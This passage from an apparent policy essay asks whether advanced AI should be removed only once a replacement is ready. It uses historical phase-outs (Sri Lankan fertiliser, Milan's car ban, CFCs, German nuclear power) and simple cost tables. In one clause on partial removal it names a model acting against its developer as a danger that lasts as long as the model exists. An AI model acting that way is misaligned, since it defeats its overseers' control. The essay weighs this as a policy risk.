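Destroying the factories would therefore need far more support at the start than passing a rule, but less afterwards than keeping the rule in place. It would also make a mistake harder to correct. If researchers found a way to build advanced AI safely, but only three years after the last factory closed, patients waiting for a treatment that depended on that AI might have to wait another decade for the chips.

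## Whether a replacement must be ready before removal

A government that wanted to phase out advanced AI could wait until a replacement worked (replacement first) or set a fixed date for removal whether or not a replacement was ready (removal first). The fixed date can be years away, as long as it is not postponed when the replacement is late.

### The case for replacement first

In April 2021 the Sri Lankan government tried to make the country's farming entirely organic by immediately banning imports of chemical fertiliser and synthetic pesticides, although farmers relied heavily on both. Harvests fell over the next two growing seasons, food prices rose, farmers protested and the country had to import a great deal of food, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka*. The government lifted the fertiliser ban in November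 2021.

Sri Lanka's plan to replace chemical fertiliser with organic fertiliser would have failed even with more notice. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* compares the nitrogen that the country's main crops need with the organic fertiliser it had or could have produced, and finds too little fertiliser in every scenario. If the government had been required to secure a replacement before banning chemical fertiliser, it would have discovered the shortage without losing a harvest.

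A government can also lose public support over a removal, even when replacements are on sale. In July 2018 the mayor of Milan announced a ban on older, dirtier cars across 72% of the city. Owners of the banned models reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's gross annual income. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of residents to compare these owners with people whose similar cars fell just outside the ban. In the 2019 European elections, the owners of banned cars were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, the right-wing populist party that opposed the policy.

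After the ban, the affected drivers still held much the same views on environmental protection as other drivers, but they seem to have resented paying for it. Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely to switch to Lega than unaffected drivers, though they had to apply for the money and may have differed from the other owners in other ways. The study did not measure whether the mayor's party gained votes among people who liked the cleaner air. Still, it suggests that a replacement is not enough if the people who lose the old technology must pay for the new one. An insurer that has to hire 14 claims handlers would probably resent the expense too.

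Removing AI too early also creates pressure for exemptions. If the removal date arrives and thousands of organisations have no alternative, each can truthfully say that the ban will hurt its customers. Officials have reason to agree to a delay, because they are blamed for the harm if they refuse but seldom if they agree. The American telecoms regulator gave more time to most carriers that had not finished their removals for a similar reason. Each exemption also makes the next harder to refuse, because a hospital that has spent money on replacement staff will object if its neighbour has kept the AI. Exempt users would also keep the data centres and suppliers in business, so everyone else could reasonably expect the ban to end.

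Governments sometimes abandon a removal. Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021), in *From terminating to transforming*, warn that a phase-out without supporting measures may fail or be reversed, as Sweden's nuclear phase-out was. If an AI phase-out were reversed, a firm that had taken the date seriously and trained staff to work without AI would have wasted the money, and would be slower to believe the next date.

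### The case for removal first

The main objection to requiring a replacement first is that nobody may build one. Dugoua explains that CFC makers dropped their early research on substitutes when they saw little sign of new rules. If governments had waited for substitutes before limiting CFCs, they might have waited a long time.

There is similar evidence from Germany's nuclear phase-out. Rogge and Johnstone, in *Exploring the role of phase-out policies for low-carbon energy transitions*, used a 2014 survey of 390 German manufacturers of renewable energy equipment. Of eight policies, the manufacturers thought the nuclear phase-out would do most to expand renewable power, ahead of the law that guaranteed a price for renewable electricity. They also thought the government had been most committed to renewables in 2011 and 2012, just after it set the reactors' closing dates. Companies that found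 government policy more credible tended to spend more on research.

The survey's findings are correlations, and companies that sell wind turbines have a reason to favour a policy that closes their competitors. Germany had been subsidising renewables for over a decade before it fixed the final dates. The survey therefore supports setting a date while paying for the replacement, but it cannot show that a date alone would have worked.

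If a government delays removing AI until its workforce can replace it, the workforce may also become less able to do so. Studies of people who learn with AI suggest that some never acquire the skill they would need to work without it. Each year of delay adds more such recruits, while the people who could train them retire.

Requiring a replacement before removal would also need somebody to judge when the replacement was good enough. The suppliers and users of the existing technology usually know most about that, but they gain from delay, as DuPont did until it had substitutes to sell.

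Finally, some dangers may not leave enough time to prepare a replacement. If a model would help someone make a biological weapon next year, spending five years training enough clerks and programmers before removing it would be too late to prevent that.

### What phase-out research has found

Scholars of technology have only recently studied removal as a subject in itself. The broadest review is by Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom, in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023). They searched a large database for academic work on phasing things out for environmental reasons and kept 868 publications, the earliest from 1976. The number of new publications rose by an average of 29% a year between 2016 and 2021, and more than half of them dealt with climate change.

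The review distinguishes a phase-out, which is gradual and gives people time to adapt, from an abrupt ban. By this definition, Sri Lanka's policy was not a phase-out, while the Montreal Protocol's falling limits on CFCs were a model phase-out.

Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom found three purposes that scholars attribute to phase-outs:

- **Substituting** means swapping a harmful thing for a better one while changing little else.
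- **Signalling** means telling investors and inventors early which technologies have no future.
- **Transforming** means using the removal to change a whole system, such as the way a country produces energy.

The purpose of a phase-out affects whether the replacement must come first. A government that only wants to substitute can wait until the replacement exists, but one that wants to signal has to announce the phase-out date before then, or the signal will come too late to be useful. The review found no discussion of signalling in the research on ozone, although Dugoua's results suggest that it was a large part of what the Montreal Protocol achieved.

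The review does not settle which order works better, because Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom classified the publications by their titles, abstracts and keywords. This shows which topics scholars discuss but does not measure which phase-outs succeeded. They report that the field has no widely accepted theory of phase-outs and that nobody knows how far the lessons of a successful one apply elsewhere. In *Decline by design* (2025), Newell, Trencher and colleagues said gaps in the evidence still limit what scholars understand about such policies.

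In their 2021 article, Rinscheid and colleagues think that phase-outs work best alongside policies that encourage alternatives, and that timing matters because a hurried replacement can create a new problem. Britain stopped burning coal for electricity but still relies heavily on natural gas. Bans on the pesticide DDT coincided with large increases in the production and use of pesticides overall. With AI, the quickest replacement for a banned model would usually be another model. A government that wanted to end the capability would have to define what counts as a replacement, or users would meet the deadline by switching providers.

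### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a replacement for advanced AI will be ready in *R* years. If the government removes AI before then, the gap costs the country *c* a year. While AI stays in use, there is a chance *h* each year of a disaster that costs *H*. If removal happens in year *t*, no later than *R*, the expected cost is:

Cost = *h* × *H* × *t* + *c* × (*R* − *t*)

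The first part is the danger people accept by waiting, and the second is the cost of the years with neither AI nor a replacement. As an illustration, *R* could be five years, *c* 2% of a year's economic output and *H* 50%. Nobody has measured any of these values.

| When AI is removed | Cost if *h* is 1% | Cost if *h* is 4% | Cost if *h* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After two years | 7% | 10% | 16% |
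| After five years | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |

Waiting for the replacement costs a quarter as much as removing AI at once if the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, and two and a half times as much if the chance is 10%. The two options cost the same at 4%, which is *c* divided by *H*.

Removing AI after two years is never the best choice in this table. Each year of waiting adds the same danger and shortens the gap by the same amount, so if waiting one year is worthwhile, so is waiting all five. The time the replacement takes, *R*, doesn't affect which choice is better, only how much is at stake. Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because one puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and the other at 10%, and most of the public argument about AI is of this kind.

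The formula is slightly simplified. If the disaster could happen only once, a 10% yearly chance would mean about a 41% chance over five years rather than 50%, and the loss from waiting would be 20.5%. This correction would not change the answer, but changing the other assumptions can.

### If the date brings the replacement forward

The history of CFCs suggests that a binding date can shorten *R*, which the calculation treats as fixed. Suppose people would build the replacement in three years if they had a binding date, but would take five years or never finish without one.

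| Policy | Replacement ready | Cost if *h* is 1% | Cost if *h* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove AI now | Year 3 | 6% | 6% |
| Fixed date in year 3 | Year 3 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Fixed date in year 3 | Year 5, two years late | 5.5% | 19% |
| Wait without a date | Year 5 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Wait without a date | Not ready after ten years | 5% so far | 50% so far |

Setting a removal date three years away is now better than waiting indefinitely, whether the danger is low or high, as long as the replacement arrives on time. If the replacement is two years late and the danger is low, waiting would have been better. At a 1% yearly risk, setting the date is still better if the chance of such a delay is below 25%. That condition is fairly hard to meet, since the Pentagon missed a far simpler deadline, though only by weeks.

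A deadline cannot shorten *R* when the replacement is physically unavailable, as organic fertiliser was in Sri Lanka. When governments limited CFCs, chemists already had a short list of promising molecules. For much office work, the equivalent would be retired or reassigned staff who remember how to do it. Where a task has grown far beyond what people ever did by hand, such as writing 45 times as much code, there may be no candidate replacement. A government would then have to accept less of the work instead of waiting for a full replacement.

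### If the gap grows as skills fade

The yearly cost of a gap, *c*, may also rise. Suppose it grows by half a percentage point each year AI stays in use, because firms let staff go and the remaining people lose practice. Suppose too that nobody prepares, so the replacement is still five years away whenever the government acts. Removing AI today would cost 10%. After four years of waiting, the gap would cost 4% a year, or 20% in all. At a 1% yearly risk, the wait would add another 2%.

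Waiting is therefore much more expensive if nobody uses the time to prepare. If firms use it to train people, the rise in *c* hardly matters, because little or no gap will be left to pay for. A government that chose replacement first would need to check each year that the replacement was getting closer to ready. It could, for example, require insurers to show how many claims their staff had settled without AI, and set a removal date if the number stopped rising.

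### Which uses could go first

A government could treat uses of AI differently depending on who or what would take over the work and how much harm an interruption would do.

| Situation | Example | What removal would require |
|---|---|---|
| People still do the work | A clinic that has kept its letter-writers | Short notice and some extra hours |
| Older or simpler software can do it | A forecasting centre that still runs its physics-based model | A test of the older system under full load |
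| The staff have gone, but the work can wait | An insurer with a backlog of routine claims | Time and money to recruit and train |
| An interruption could kill people | A hospital that relies on AI to spot urgent scans | A working replacement, or an exemption with an end date |

The first group is probably large, because most workers in most occupations still don't use AI. The case for having a replacement ready before removal is strongest for the last group. Nobody would accept missed cancers to keep to a timetable unless the AI system was very dangerous.

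Governments began phasing out CFCs with an easy use, spray cans. The United States banned them in most spray cans by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same. But Dugoua finds that these early bans did not increase research on substitutes for refrigerators, foams and solvents. The Montreal Protocol did, because countries could meet its limits only by also replacing CFCs in refrigeration and industry.

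Sorting can cut the total cost considerably. Return to the case where the yearly risk is 4%, so that removing everything now and waiting for everything both cost 10%. Suppose the easy uses account for 0.8 points of the 2% yearly gap, and people can replace them in six months. The other uses account for the remaining 1.2 points and need the full five years. If the danger is proportional to use, the easy uses cause 40% of it:

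- Six months without the easy uses: 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.4%
- Five years of danger from the other uses: 60% of 10% = 6%
- Total: 6.4%

The saving depends on the danger falling as use falls. That was true of CFCs, because those that were never made could not reach the ozone layer, but it may not be true of AI. If the danger is that someone steals a model's weights, or that the model acts against its developer, it exists as long as the model does. Ending half the uses would then reduce it very little, and the total would be 10.4%, slightly worse than waiting. Removing the easy uses early might still be worthwhile as a rehearsal.

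Using AI to develop stronger AI might be both the most dangerous use and one that few outsiders depend on. If the main fear is an intelligence explosion, a government could end that use first without delaying patient letters. The developers would bear most of the losses.

### If the loss is permanent, or removal does not prevent it

A country could recover from losing half a year's output, but many people who want to remove advanced AI fear a harm from which nobody would recover. If *H* were 20 years of output instead of half a year, the break-even risk would fall from 4% a year to 0.1%, and immediate removal would be cheaper at any higher risk. Human extinction can't sensibly be measured in output, and almost any credible risk of it would seem to justify acting at once.

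The risk of extinction is the strongest argument for removing AI before a replacement is ready, and also the easiest to misuse. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.01%, so the answer would depend on a guess. A gap between removal and replacement can also do permanent harm. Higher electricity prices after Japan's reactors stopped appear to have caused deaths, and a gap in medical AI could too. But extinction would be a larger loss and an irreversible one, whereas a society that removes AI too early can usually bring it back if it has kept the weights and the means to make chips. It is reasonable to give that difference considerable weight without letting it decide every case.

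The calculation also assumes that removal ends the danger. If one country removes AI and others keep it, that country bears all the losses from the gap but escapes only part of the risk. If its own systems account for a fifth of the danger it faces, the break-even risk rises from 4% a year to 20%. Removing AI before a replacement is ready is therefore much easier to justify when a country can end the danger by itself, as with a faulty system in its own hospitals, than when every government must act.

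### What a capability ceiling changes

Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 10%, but nine of those ten percentage points come from models that nobody has trained yet. An effective ceiling would cut the yearly risk to 1% and create no gap in service, because existing systems would keep running. The expected loss from waiting five years for a replacement would then be 2.5% instead of 25%, which is less than the 10% expected from removing everything now.

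With a ceiling, the country would also give up whatever the new models would have added. Immediate removal gives that up too, so the loss matters only when comparing the ceiling with waiting without one. In this example, the ceiling is worth having unless the improvements would be worth more than 4.5% of output a year. Enthusiasts expect more than that from AI, so they would reject the ceiling unless they also thought the danger was greater than the example assumes.

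If nine of the ten points came from existing models instead, a ceiling would reduce the loss from waiting only from 25% to 22.5%, and immediate removal would still lead to a far smaller loss. The case for a ceiling gets weaker as existing models become more dangerous. Because a ceiling leaves dependence in place, a government might still need to set removal dates for particular uses. Otherwise, the five years could pass without anyone becoming better prepared.

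### Why well-known cases can mislead

The historical cases people remember are not a fair sample for judging whether a replacement must be ready before a technology is removed. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held a technology back. For example, few people know that governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust.

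Maas has compiled a list of about 160 possible cases of restraint, and says that many need much more study. Some may not be restraint. For example, the list includes early electric cars. Maas thinks they lost to petrol cars partly because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation.

Most of the technologies on the list never came into wide use. Nobody had to replace the nuclear-powered aircraft, because no airline or air force relied on it. The list is therefore better evidence about stopping new AI models than about removing existing ones. Maas is cautious even about applying it to new models. Several of the abandoned projects needed long development with no profitable product along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI has many developers, and they have plenty of paying customers at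 every stage.

Among technologies that people did depend on, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked. When a government considers removing something but drops the idea because too many people need it, it leaves little for historians to study. Governments are also more likely to set a date when they can already see a replacement coming. Successful removals would therefore tend to have both a firm date and a nearby replacement, and it would be hard to tell which mattered. About 30 countries have promised to stop using coal for electricity, but their pledges don't require a faster decline than countries have achieved before. Jessica Jewell, who studied the pledges, calls this "largely business as usual", according to Scimex's *The rate of coal and gas power decline we need now*.

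A better method is to collect every case that meets a fixed test. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) covers 105 countries between 1960 and 2018 and identifies 147 rapid declines in coal, oil or gas use over a decade, some of them only pledged. Declines were faster in smaller countries and where electricity demand was growing slowly. The fastest declines in large systems happened when countries replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supply. They already knew how to build these replacements.

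This gives some support to both rules, but it is not encouraging for AI, where demand is growing very fast. The sample also includes only declines that happened or that governments promised, so it cannot show how many governments wanted to give up a fuel but never managed to start.
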